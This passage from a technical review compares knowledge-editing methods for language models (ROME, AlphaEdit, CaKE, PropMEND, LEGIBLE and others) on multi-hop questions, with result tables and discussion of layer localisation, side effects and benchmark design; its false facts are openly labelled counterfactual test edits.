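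### Writing the same fact into six layers

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tests the effect of edit depth without using two-hop prompts. The researchers used ROME to edit GPT-J at layer 5, 10, 15 or 20. They then edited several layers together, which they call Redundant Editing, by calculating each layer's change separately on the original model and putting all the changed layers into one model.

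The table shows the percentage of edited facts and two-hop questions that the model answered correctly. The last column, based on 100 edits in a separate dataset, CounterFact, shows how often the model still preferred the correct old object for neighbouring subjects.

| Edited layers | New fact first: recalled | New fact first: two-hop | New fact second: recalled | New fact second: two-hop | Neighbouring facts preserved |
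|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 96.7 | 25.4 | 88.9 | 16.2 | 38.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

The paper identifies three ways in which ROME fails. First, an edit to an early layer misses a fact used as the second step, which the researchers call "hopping too late", after Biran and colleagues. Second, edits to late layers generalise poorly to new wordings, which fits the falling similarity between keys. Third, the model overfits and answers a chained question with the newly written object, even though that object is only the bridge entity.

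The first two failures partly mask each other. After an edit at layer 20, the model answers only 10.0% of questions that use the new fact as the second step, but it recalls only 28.1% of those facts at all. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 36%, compared with 5% at layer 5. For facts used as the first step, the same ratio falls from 31% at layer 5 to 10% at layer 20. These ratios are rough, but they rise with depth for second-step facts and fall for first-step facts, as the hop-by-hop view predicts.

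To measure overfitting, the researchers removed the new bridge entity from the possible outputs and counted how many more questions the model then got right. These extra questions made up 3.2% of the correct answers in the unedited model, 29.8% after an edit at layer 5 and 55.8% after edits at six layers, so adding copies made overfitting worse.

Redundant Editing worked best with a combination of six layers, which raised the average two-hop accuracy of the two groups by 15.5 percentage points, from 16.1% to 31.6%. The paper reports this as the minimum improvement, but editing two layers added only about one point and four layers about four. The improvement with six layers came entirely from questions in which the new fact was the second step. When it was the first step, as in the Mathews question, editing six layers did worse than editing one.

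Editing six layers had severe side effects. The model then preferred the new, false object for 83% of neighbouring subjects. Its text also became repetitive, and its fluency score fell from 621 to 290. Each of the six changes was large enough to produce the new answer alone, so together they may have overwhelmed other information.

This casts doubt on the improvement. When the edited fact is the second step, the right answer is the object the edit has just inserted. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, a model that outputs "Spain" as the country of almost any building will also output it for the tallest building in the world. The six-layer model could identify the bridge entity in only 50.1% of these chains, yet it answered 39.8% of the full questions correctly. Some of those answers may not have needed chaining. The researchers could have tested this by asking similar questions about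 other buildings and counting how often the answer was still "Spain".

### Query neurons and value neurons

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, choose which layers to edit by looking at individual neurons. A neuron in an MLP layer has one key and one value vector. They call it a value neuron if its value vector makes the answer more likely, and a query neuron if it helps activate value neurons without directly making the answer more likely.

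If h is the hidden state before the neuron adds its vector v, and w is the answer, the score for a value neuron is:

I(v) = log p(w | h + v) − log p(w | h)

A query neuron's score is the inner product of its vector with a key, and is meant to measure how strongly the neuron activates value neurons. On this account, the country in the Picasso question acts through query neurons, which activate the value neurons that supply the country's capital.

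Yang and colleagues tested this in GPT-J by disabling the 100 highest-scoring query neurons in layer 16 or 18. Performance on two-hop questions fell by 46.2% for layer 16 and 61.9% for layer 18. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19, but changed little in other layers. This suggests that some later neurons depend on the earlier ones. It doesn't show that the model stores the fact in both sets of neurons, because the earlier ones may only help to identify the fact's subject.

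ACE then uses PMET to edit both the value layers and the query layers. On questions that the unedited models answered almost perfectly, it raised accuracy from PMET's 37.0% to 46.5% in GPT-J and from 20.8% to 58.2% in Qwen3-8B. PMET is a weak baseline on Qwen3-8B, where AlphaEdit alone scored 45.6%. ACE scored 61.5% there when it used AlphaEdit instead of PMET, so the benefit of the extra layers is closer to 16 points than 37. In GPT-J, ACE did worse than PMET and much worse than MEMIT on questions with only one edited fact.

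Without edits to the three most important query layers, ACE's accuracy fell to 38.8% in GPT-J and 45.3% in Qwen3-8B. Without edits to the two most important value layers, it fell to 34.0% and 34.7%. Yang and colleagues also let the other editors change as many layers as ACE, but this barely helped. PMET reached only 38.3% with nine layers in GPT-J and 21.1% with eight in Qwen3-8B. The number of edited layers therefore doesn't explain ACE's advantage, but their location might.

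The ACE paper is inconsistent about where those locations are in GPT-J. It gives the query layers as 16 to 18 in one passage and 3 to 8 in another. It gives the value layers as 28 to 30 and as 26 to 28, although GPT-J has only 28 layers. ACE edits nine layers, which matches the total for 3 to 8 and 26 to 28, so those are probably the layers it edits. If so, its "query" edits cover the same early layers that PMET edits by default.

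The prompts also included worked examples of written reasoning. These examples lead the model to split a chained question into single-fact questions, so ACE's scores can't show that it repaired the late lookup needed for direct answers.

### Restricting the change to a mapped circuit

Zhao and colleagues sorted attention heads by their role in each hop and also developed an editing method called MCircKE. It estimates how much each connection in the model contributes to an answer, then changes only the components on the most important connections. Unlike the other methods, it can change attention heads as well as MLP layers.

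The mapping compares paired prompts, such as the earlier questions about Fernando Santos and Lionel Messi. If x is the signal on a connection e, and L is the loss used to compare the outputs, its importance is roughly:

φ(e) ≈ (x clean − x corrupted) × average of ∂L/∂x

A single gradient can be close to zero even for an important component, if that component is already fully active. To reduce this problem, the method averages gradients over five steps from the corrupted input to the clean one. It keeps between 4,000 and 10,000 connections, depending on the model, and uses LoRA to train the components they join.

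The training text states only the single new fact, but the mapping uses the full multi-hop question, built from the facts in the same test item. The researchers therefore supply the chain that the edited fact belongs to before they test the method on that chain. Someone updating Santos's citizenship would not know whether later questions would be about his country's head of state, capital or currency.

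With this advantage, MCircKE had the highest multi-hop accuracy in all four models.

| Model | ROME | LoRA | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 15.0 | 24.1 | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 12.5 | 25.6 | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-J | 23.2 | 9.8 | 56.3 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0 | 31.2 | 35.4 | 46.2 |

The lead over CaKE was only three points in GPT-J, and the Qwen scores are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Yao and colleagues got 63.1% for CaKE and 8.8% for ROME with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the same version of MQuAKE, but ROME did better than CaKE in the newer test. The choice of model and test procedure may matter as much as the editing method.

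The most useful experiment compares the mapped circuit with other parts of GPT-2 Large, on 1,000 cases.

| Components updated | Single-fact accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped circuit | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| Whole model | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| MLP layers only | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| Random connections, same number | 26.4 | 15.1 |

The MLP result counts against the idea that an editor only has to update an early and a late copy of a fact. Training could change every MLP layer, early and late, yet the model used the new fact in few chained questions. IFMET's experiments suggest that, because the training text named the subject, nothing in it led the late layers to learn the fact in the form that a chained question needs. But MCircKE trained on the same kind of text and did much better, so the choice of components also made a difference.

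The random control is less informative than it looks, because the model failed to learn most of the single facts with random connections and so had little chance of answering chained questions. It is also unclear what this control changed in the model. GPT-2 Large has 720 attention heads and 36 MLP layers, so 4,000 random connections would involve nearly all of them. If the researchers trained every component that a chosen connection joined, the result should have been close to the result of training the whole model.

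A better control would use a circuit of the same size mapped from the single-fact question, or from a chained question about someone else. Zhao and colleagues found that circuits for different questions overlap far more than expected by chance. If another question's circuit worked equally well, MCircKE would have identified components the model uses to answer such questions in general, not the places where it stores one particular fact.

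### When finding a fact doesn't help to edit it

All these methods assume that an editor should change the components a model uses to recall a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, the researchers used causal tracing to measure how much information about the answer each layer carried. They then edited the fact with ROME at different layers to see whether edits worked best where tracing found the most information.

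Tracing results barely predicted how well an edit worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how strongly the edited model favoured the new object, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, edits were even slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). The tests covered four editing methods in all, and other kinds of change such as erasing or strengthening facts. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

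"Does Localization Inform Editing?" found that the editing method ROME worked well at nearly every layer tested, with average scores above 96% at all but the last. The paper suggests that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, and summarises its hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

The gate offers a partial explanation. ROME computes the key in the chosen layer from the subject's name, so a direct question that names the subject will open the gate whether or not that layer stored the original fact. Chained questions don't always name the subject, and the study didn't include any, so its results are compatible with the finding that depth matters for chains. But they undermine the use of a successful edit as evidence of where the model had stored the fact.

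Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extend this argument with a different kind of edit. They tried to make the answers of Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, more truthful. Earlier researchers had identified 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. With a simple editing method, changing these heads worked far better than changing 16 random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

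Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible change for each set of heads. The random heads now worked about as well as the chosen ones, and both sets came close to the result of training all the heads. When Wang and Veitch tested 24 random heads one at a time, five were each as effective as the full set, and none of the five had stood out in the original search. The chosen heads had looked special largely because the simple editing method used the same measurements that were used to choose them.

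Truthfulness is a general tendency that many parts of a model might influence, so a single fact could behave differently. Zhao and colleagues also used training, and their random connections did much worse than the mapped ones. Still, one successful edit shows that a location is special only if equally well-trained edits elsewhere fail.

### Several copies or several chances to intervene

Editing several layers could improve the score even if the model stored the old fact only once. Suppose a model stores Spain's capital once, in its later layers, and uses that copy both for direct questions and for the question about Picasso's country. A ROME edit in an early layer could still make it answer "Hartford" to a direct question, by changing what the word "Spain" leads to. The Picasso question would bypass that edit and reach the original copy. A second edit, in the later layers, would then change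 that answer too.

An edit can also work without removing the old fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* found that the old answer was still among the model's ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases after a ROME edit. The researchers take this as a sign that the edit adds a stronger competing signal. Writing to more layers gives that signal more chances to override the old one, wherever the original fact is stored.

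Evidence of duplicate storage must come from the unedited model. A researcher could disable the components that retrieve Spain's capital when the question names Spain, and check whether the model can still give the capital of Picasso's country. The reverse test would disable the later lookup and ask the direct question. If the model could still answer each kind of question without the other's components, it would have two usable copies of the fact. None of these editing papers reports both tests for the same facts. The small network that Wang and colleagues trained on invented facts remains the clearest example of duplicate storage.

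An editor may still need to change a fact in more than one place, because nobody knows in advance how a later question will use it. When a question asks for the capital of Mathews's country, a single edit in an early layer is in the right place, and extra copies may do more harm than good. But the same edit would probably not change the answer to a question that describes Mathews without naming him and asks for his citizenship. The new citizenship would then also have to be available in later layers, under a key that matches the description.

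## Whether a new fact needs practice or a different form

After an edit that makes Eddie Mathews a British citizen, a model may output his new citizenship but still fail to name the capital of his country. One explanation is that the model lacks practice. It was trained to repeat the new fact but not to reason with it, so an editor should add training examples that require such reasoning. The other explanation is that the edit stored the fact in the wrong form. The later layers can already get from a country to its capital, but they don't receive a hidden state that they can use as a representation of the United Kingdom. In that case, the added examples would help only if they happened to change that state.

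### Exercises for each new fact

Yao and colleagues built CaKE on the idea that a new fact needs practice. For every edit, another language model fills in templates to produce training text. Some of this text states the new fact in several wordings, and the rest consists of two kinds of small puzzles.

In one kind of puzzle for the Mathews edit, one person would wear red clothes, another blue and Eddie Mathews green, and the model would have to name the country of citizenship of the person in green. It has to work out who is in green before it can recall his citizenship, which should push the new fact into later layers. In the other kind, the model has to recall the new fact first. A book about countries mentions the United Kingdom on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to say which page shows Mathews's country of citizenship. The clothes and page numbers are arbitrary, so the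 puzzles don't reveal that the answer to the test question is London.

CaKE then uses LoRA to fine-tune all the layers on this text. On MQuAKE-CF, it raised multi-hop accuracy in Llama-3-8B to 57.3%, compared with 17.6% for ROME. In Qwen2.5-7B, CaKE reached 61.4% and ROME 10.7%. CaKE also gave "London" in the Mathews example, where MEMIT, AlphaEdit and plain LoRA had failed. The edited Llama model scored within a point of the original on four general tests of knowledge, common sense and reasoning.

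ROME differs from CaKE in too many ways for comparing them to show that the puzzles caused the improvement. LoRA training on the bare facts is a closer comparison, and it scored 27.6% on chained questions in Llama-3-8B and 24.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. But the Qwen model trained this way could answer only 35.1% of the single facts, less than half the share it could answer before the edits, so it had little chance of answering chained questions. Plain LoRA worked properly in Llama-3-70B, where it got 93.1% of the single facts right. In that model it scored 53.2% on chained questions and CaKE scored 65.4%, an advantage of about 12 points.

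### Questions that end in the new fact

Much of the dispute depends on which chained questions a benchmark contains. Shi sorted MQuAKE's two-hop test cases by the position of the edited fact and found that in 241 of the 300 cases for Qwen2.5-7B, the answer is the newly written object. The question about Picasso is one example. If an edit makes Hartford the capital of Spain, the capital of Picasso's country is also Hartford, the word the edit trained the model to produce. Plain fine-tuning on the new fact and six paraphrases was enough to produce correct answers to 81% to 89% of such questions.

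The Mathews question belongs to the minority, the two-hop-curse questions, whose answer is never the new object.

With this mix, the average score is a poor measure of performance on the harder questions. A method that answers 85% of the 241 questions and none of the other 59 would score 68%. If it answered 30% of the 59, it would score 74%, and if it answered 70%, it would score 82%. Improving by 40 points on questions like the Mathews one would therefore raise the overall score by only 8 points.

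Shi retested CaKE on 213 two-hop-curse questions. After CaKE edits, Qwen2.5-7B answered 27% correctly, Llama-3-8B 34% and Qwen3-8B 31%. After plain fine-tuning, each model answered 30% correctly. On the full mix of two-hop cases, CaKE beat fine-tuning by 4 to 7 points, so its puzzles seem to have helped mainly with questions that end in the new object.

One possible reason is that the page puzzle includes the words "United Kingdom" next to the page number. The model can find the answer by attending to those words, without looking anything up in its weights. To answer the Mathews question, it has to go from a hidden state to a stored capital. The puzzle gives it no practice at that step.

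### Stories and questions the model writes itself

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) argue that updating knowledge is a problem of reasoning rather than memorisation. The practice they give a model is much closer to the questions that people editing models care about.

They begin by having a language model turn the new fact into a short news story. For an edit that makes Japan the birthplace of baseball, the story reports that archaeologists have found rulebooks from 1630. The model that they want to edit then writes questions that combine the new fact with something it already knows. In the tests on MQuAKE, each fact had about 30 training questions. A copy of the model, the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its prompt. The edited model, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually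 without the story. Training reduces the difference between their outputs:

D( p_teacher(r | c, q) ‖ p_student(r | q) )

Here q is the question, r is a response and c is the story. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when teacher and student give every response the same probability.

After training that included chained practice questions, Qwen3-32B directly answered 89.0% of the chained questions in a filtered part of MQuAKE-CF. When Gao and colleagues instead trained it in the same way on rewordings of the single-fact question, it answered only 36.0%. Llama 3.1-70B scored 84.8% with the chained practice and 52.6% with the rewordings. Both kinds of training taught the models nearly all the single facts, so the difference must come from the chained practice questions.

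This is the largest reported benefit of practice, but it may not show that the models learned to reason with the new facts. One edit makes Martin Luther King Jr. a citizen of Vietnam, and its practice questions cover the capital, currency and official language of his country. A model could learn those answers separately and later recall "Hanoi" directly. When Gao and colleagues reworded the test questions, Llama's accuracy fell only slightly, to 82.7%, but the reworded questions still relied on the same second fact. To rule out direct recall, the test questions would have to use relations missing from the practice questions.

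Gao and colleagues also created FictBio, a set of 38 realistic updates, many of which put an invented person into a public office. Most of its evaluation questions come from MQuAKE-T. For example, one type is about who heads the government of a historical figure's country, and the correct answer is the new name. Plain fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B answered 86.5% of the MQuAKE-T questions correctly, not far below the full method's 93.8%. The gap was much wider on 32 harder questions that required two or three new facts, where plain fine-tuning scored 36.5% and the full method scored 71.9%.

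Practice also affects whether a reasoning model uses the new fact. After a ROME edit, Qwen3-32B gave the new FictBio fact 90.3% of the time when it answered directly, but only 5.3% of the time when it reasoned in writing first. For AlphaEdit, the share fell from 96.5% to 17.5%. Ye and colleagues had found that edits often carried over into the written answers of recent models, so the effect of written reasoning evidently varies between models and tests.

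Even the method with chained practice could fail in this way. The accuracy of a student trained only on the teacher's final answers fell from 89.0% to 43.6% on MQuAKE when it reasoned in writing. In one case the model recalled an absurd new fact, labelled it "fictional" and went back to the old one. Training on the teacher's written reasoning as well raised accuracy to 83.0%. The stories also helped, because without them the teacher often wrote that it was only assuming a fact the user had supplied, and the student learned to treat the fact the same way. These failures are separate from the failure to combine facts in a direct answer, and a better hidden state for Mathews's country might not prevent them.

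### Learning how to make an edit

*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) uses practice to train the editor instead of the model it edits. The editor is a hypernetwork, a second neural network that calculates changes to the model's weights. It takes the gradient, the weight change that would make the model more likely to repeat the new fact, and converts it into a different weight change.

During training, Liu and colleagues apply the converted change and ask the edited model questions that depend on the fact. They then adjust the hypernetwork to reduce its loss on the answers:

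L = −(1/P) Σ log p_edited(aᵢ | qᵢ)

The sum covers P questions q and their answers a, and another term discourages changes to unrelated outputs. After training on thousands of such examples, the hypernetwork can make an edit from the text of a new fact alone.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the practice questions with rewordings of the new fact, the accuracy of a smaller version of PropMEND on chained questions fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. But the edited model gets no practice with the facts it later receives. The hypernetwork may have learned to write those facts in a form the model can use, in which case PropMEND's success would support both diagnoses.

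Liu and colleagues also found a divide much like the one in MQuAKE. On RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts that should change after an edit, they separated questions whose answers appear in the text of the edit from those whose answers do not. Further training on the new fact raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 11.6% to 76.0% on the first group but lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% on the second. PropMEND scored 75.7% on the first group and 22.4% on the second, where the next best editor, MEMIT, scored 12.7%.

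To test how far the skill carried over, they wrote facts linking invented people to well-known entities. A question might ask for the currency of the country where Adam Jacobson was born. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy.

| Entities and relations in the test | Unedited model | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen in the hypernetwork's training | 8.0 | 64.0 | 98.5 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 34.7 | 42.2 |
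| New relations | 10.5 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 17.7 | 17.8 |

The larger version had about 20 times as many parameters and more than seven times as much training data. It became almost perfect at the inferences it had practised but no better at those in which everything was new. The model could often make these inferences when the fact was in the prompt, scoring 51.9% on the hardest set. PropMEND seems to have learned ways to support particular kinds of inference more than a general way to write facts.

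### Facts memorised in the wrong layers

An intermediate diagnosis is that the model has learned the new fact well enough but has not stored it in the layers that do the reasoning. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on real biomedical and academic facts that were mostly new to them. For example, a model learns that a certain gene is active in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets that gene, then has to name the drug that targets genes active in the embryo. Both facts are new to the model, whereas the Mathews edit combines a new fact with an old one.

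Six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters memorised at least 97% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the chained questions. Dai and colleagues then took the hidden state of the question's first entity from one layer and inserted it into another layer of the same question. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the biomedical questions rose from 12.4% to 50.4% when they counted a question as correct if any pair of layers gave the right answer. The inserted state came from the model itself, so it added no new facts.

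The researchers conclude that training often stores a new fact in early or late layers without making it available to the middle layers, where the model combines facts. Once the model can repeat the fact, the training loss is close to zero, so further training changes little. Among runs where the model eventually learned to answer the chained question, a suitable pair of layers existed as soon as it had memorised the facts in 73% of runs for Llama-3.1-8B and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. At that point, the models could answer without help in only 12% and 5% of these runs, respectively.

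Some of the repaired answers may be luck, because a 28-layer model has 784 pairs of layers to try. Inserting a state from an unrelated question raised accuracy to 19.4%, but this control used only one insertion per layer. A fair control would have as many attempts as the main test.

Dai and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training method called LRSD. It adds a term that makes the subject's state in a middle layer resemble its state in a later one:

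L_LRSD = ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

The middle layer is halfway through the network and the late layer three-quarters of the way through. The method treats the late state as a fixed target and uses no chained questions. Accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B. It rose less in two Llama models, from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%.

Their pilot runs complicate the explanation. In Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. If the main problem were that the fact had reached only the later layers, the direction of the pull should matter. Perhaps the method helps by making the two layers' formats more similar, which would make this diagnosis similar to Shi's.

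### Writing the country as the model reads it

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to ordinary fine-tuning. One changes how the model represents the bridge entity, and the other keeps similar descriptions from changing with it.

Let s be the subject of the edited fact and o its new object. The description d(s) is a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Eddie Mathews". At a chosen layer t, h(d(s)) is the edited model's hidden state at the end of that phrase. The target e(o) is the unedited model's state for the new object when it reads "This is about o". The first term is the squared distance between them, relative to the size of the target:

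L_read = ‖h(d(s)) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²

The second term applies to a few other subjects s′ with the same relation. If h₀ is the state in the unedited model, it is:

L_keep = average over s′ of ‖h(d(s′)) − h₀(d(s′))‖² / ‖h₀(d(s′))‖²

L_keep is zero if the edit leaves the descriptions of those subjects exactly as they were. Shi adds both terms to the usual loss for predicting the text of the new fact:

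L = L_LM + 3(L_read + L_keep)

For the Mathews edit in Qwen2.5-7B, L_LM would train the model on seven wordings of the statement that Eddie Mathews is a citizen of the United Kingdom. The editor would run the unedited model on "This is about the United Kingdom" and save its layer 24 state at "Kingdom" as the target. L_read would then move the model's state at the last token of "the country of citizenship of Eddie Mathews" and "Eddie Mathews's country of citizenship" towards that target. The method uses four such descriptions, with nouns supplied by the model. L_keep would keep the states for the same descriptions of three other people from changing, so that Toni Morrison's country, for instance, would still read as the United States.

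The training text never mentions London. If the edit works, the model's representation at the end of "the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of" should also come to resemble that of the United Kingdom, despite the different wording. Later layers can then retrieve the capital as they would for any British person. About three-quarters of Shi's test questions used wordings that matched no training description, and LEGIBLE did about as well on them as on the others.

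Shi set the layer t at the end of each model's reading window, the range of layers in which the second hop uses the bridge entity. When the state matched the target only at the start of the window, it drifted away again in later layers, and accuracy on two-hop-curse questions was 57% to 59%. Matching it at the end gave 62% to 71%, since changing a late state also requires changing the layers that produce it.

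### Testing form against practice

The table shows the percentage of the 213 two-hop-curse questions that each method answered correctly in Shi's tests. The first row gives the unedited model's accuracy on the same chains with their original facts.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
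| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| Self-written practice questions | 34 | 38 | 38 |
| LRSD | 23 | 11 | 25 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

LEGIBLE answered about twice as many questions correctly as CaKE. It also beat the unedited models, but in that comparison the original and edited questions rely on different second facts. For example, the original question may rely on the capital of the United States and the edited one on the capital of the United Kingdom, and these may not be equally easy to recall. Under a stricter score that rejected answers also naming the bridge entity or the old answer, LEGIBLE fell to between 45% and 53% but stayed well ahead of the others.

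The result also holds beyond MQuAKE. On the RippleEdits questions that use the new object as a bridge, LEGIBLE answered 49% to 63% correctly, compared with 29% to 31% for CaKE. It also raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 17% to 49% on Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people and real entities. The model answered 67% correctly when the question named the real entity, so a large part of the gap remained.

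A further test kept the LEGIBLE procedure the same and changed only the target state. Accuracy was 22% to 23% when the target was the output vector of the new object, which directly favours saying its name. It was 25% to 27% with the input embedding and 15% to 23% with the state for an unrelated entity. Accuracy was much higher, at 49% to 67%, with a state taken while the model was copying the object's name. Shi attributes this to the state still containing the model's reading of the entity. Most targets gave no benefit, so the extra training on descriptions cannot explain the improvement.

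Shi also used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, which added no new information and no chained practice questions. The test questions used second relations and descriptions absent from training, and the unedited model could answer each single fact they relied on. Accuracy on the chained questions rose from 75% to 89%, whereas plain fine-tuning on the same facts reduced it to 57%. The method had evidently made familiar facts easier to use, but it did not teach a general skill, since rewriting 120 facts of one relation raised accuracy on other facts of that relation only from 54% to 56%.

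Together with the earlier experiments that replaced the bridge state, these results make a strong case that form matters, but the case against practice is weaker. Shi's version of the self-written questions used about five per edit and gave the teacher only the fact, while Gao and colleagues used about 30 and gave it a background story. We therefore can't infer from the smaller version's weak score how well the full method would work.

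Shi also tested LRSD under different conditions, making one edit at a time, whereas Dai and colleagues had trained it on 1,000 facts together. In Llama-3-8B, LRSD left only 7% of unrelated facts intact, so its 11% score on chained questions reflects general damage to the model as well as any fault in the diagnosis.

Practice can do better than LEGIBLE when it closely matches the test. LEGIBLE raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 8% to 34% on those of Liu and colleagues' questions about invented people that resembled PropMEND's training data. PropMEND had reached 64% on such questions in a much smaller model, although Liu and colleagues had first reinforced that model's knowledge of the real entities. On the set with unfamiliar entities and relations, LEGIBLE raised accuracy from 4% to 21%, compared with 17.7% for PropMEND. The advantage of practice seems to disappear when the inference is unfamiliar,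 though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

Practice and a different form may also be two ways to make the same change. If enough exercises teach a model to represent Mathews's country as the United Kingdom, later layers can use that representation as they would after a LEGIBLE edit. One could test this by measuring the bridge state before and after Gao and colleagues' full training, and asking the model about second relations that the exercises left out. If the bridge state still represented the United States but the model answered the practised questions correctly, it would probably have learned those answers separately.

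### Why AlphaEdit looks both good and bad

AlphaEdit is further evidence that chained practice isn't always necessary. It uses no exercises and no target for the bridge state, yet models edited with it answered 46% to 53% of the two-hop-curse questions correctly, close to the unedited models' accuracy on their original facts.

Accuracy was only 2% to 12% when the subject of the edited fact was the bridge entity, as in the question about Picasso's country, because such questions do not activate an edit made to the early layers. With LEGIBLE, accuracy on these questions was 73% to 94%. But their answer is the new object, so they test whether the model can use the edited fact as a second step, not whether it can use that fact to reach another one.

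MQuAKE contains mostly questions of this type, so AlphaEdit scored only 10% to 19% on the full mix of two-hop cases, compared with 73% to 75% for CaKE. These averages don't show that AlphaEdit did better than CaKE on questions like the Mathews one.

### Side effects and larger models

A method could make the new country easy for the model to use but damage what the model knows about other people. Shi measured locality, meaning whether other facts survive the edit, with two sets of facts that the unedited model had answered correctly. One set contains neighbouring facts, which have the same relation but a different subject, such as Toni Morrison's citizenship, and the other contains unrelated facts. The table gives percentages for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

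| Model and method | All two-hop cases | Two-hop-curse questions | Neighbouring facts kept | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain fine-tuning | 71 | 30 | 42 | 83 |
| 7B, CaKE | 75 | 27 | 39 | 82 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 19 | 53 | 98 | 99 |
| 7B, LEGIBLE | 83 | 71 | 66 | 92 |
| 14B, plain fine-tuning | 78 | 38 | 36 | 73 |
| 14B, CaKE | 81 | 42 | 30 | 68 |
| 14B, LEGIBLE | 87 | 78 | 56 | 78 |

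LEGIBLE preserved more neighbouring facts than the other fine-tuning methods, but a single edit still changed a third of those facts in the 7B model. AlphaEdit changed almost none. The L_keep term accounts for much of LEGIBLE's advantage over CaKE. In an earlier version with handwritten descriptions, the term raised the share of neighbouring facts preserved from 32% to 47%. Holding 30 other subjects in place instead of three also raised the share, from 64% to 80% in a separate set of development cases. Accuracy on the two-hop-curse questions in that set held up, but accuracy on all its chained questions fell from 77% to 71%.

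CaKE's own locality tests had shown almost no damage, because they measured general abilities such as arithmetic and common sense. A model can keep those abilities and still give the wrong citizenship for many people, so anyone editing a model would need to test both general abilities and facts of this kind.

In the 14B model, LEGIBLE again scored higher on two-hop-curse questions (78%) than the unedited model did on the original facts (61%). But CaKE improved more with size, gaining 15 points between the 7B and 14B models while LEGIBLE gained 7, which narrowed LEGIBLE's lead from 44 points to 36. The share of unrelated facts that LEGIBLE preserved also fell, from 92% in the 7B model to 78% in the 14B model.

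Two sizes are too few to show a trend, and 14 billion parameters is still small. Gao and colleagues used models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and chained practice worked far better there than in Shi's tests. A replication at that scale would have to compare LEGIBLE with Gao's full method, including the stories and all the practice questions, report two-hop-curse questions separately, and withhold some second relations from the practice questions. If LEGIBLE still did better on those relations, the case that a new fact needs a different form would be much stronger. If the full practice method did equally well and left the bridge state closer to the new entity, practice would be another way to produce the right form.

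The replication should also make many edits to the same model. In Shi's main tests, each edit had its own set of added weights, but someone updating a model would need thousands of facts to work together. When Shi rewrote 213 familiar facts in one shared set of weights, accuracy on the chained questions rose from 75% to only 81%, compared with 89% when each fact had its own set. With many edits, Mathews's country might no longer be distinct enough for later layers to use, even if each edit would have worked alone.

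## Which consequences of an edit should follow

For the Mathews edit, success has meant that the model answers "London" when asked for the capital of his country. That answer is right only if the United Kingdom keeps its capital when Mathews becomes British, which nobody would dispute. But his citizenship also bears on other facts, such as where he was born, and it is much less clear whether the edit should change those. Requiring an edit to be consistent with the rest of the chain is therefore reasonable for some facts and too strong for others.

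### Six tests of one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) sorts the facts related to an edit into six categories and introduces the RippleEdits benchmark to test them. Its running example is an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Category | Question after the edit | Expected result |
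|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe now counts |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
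| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

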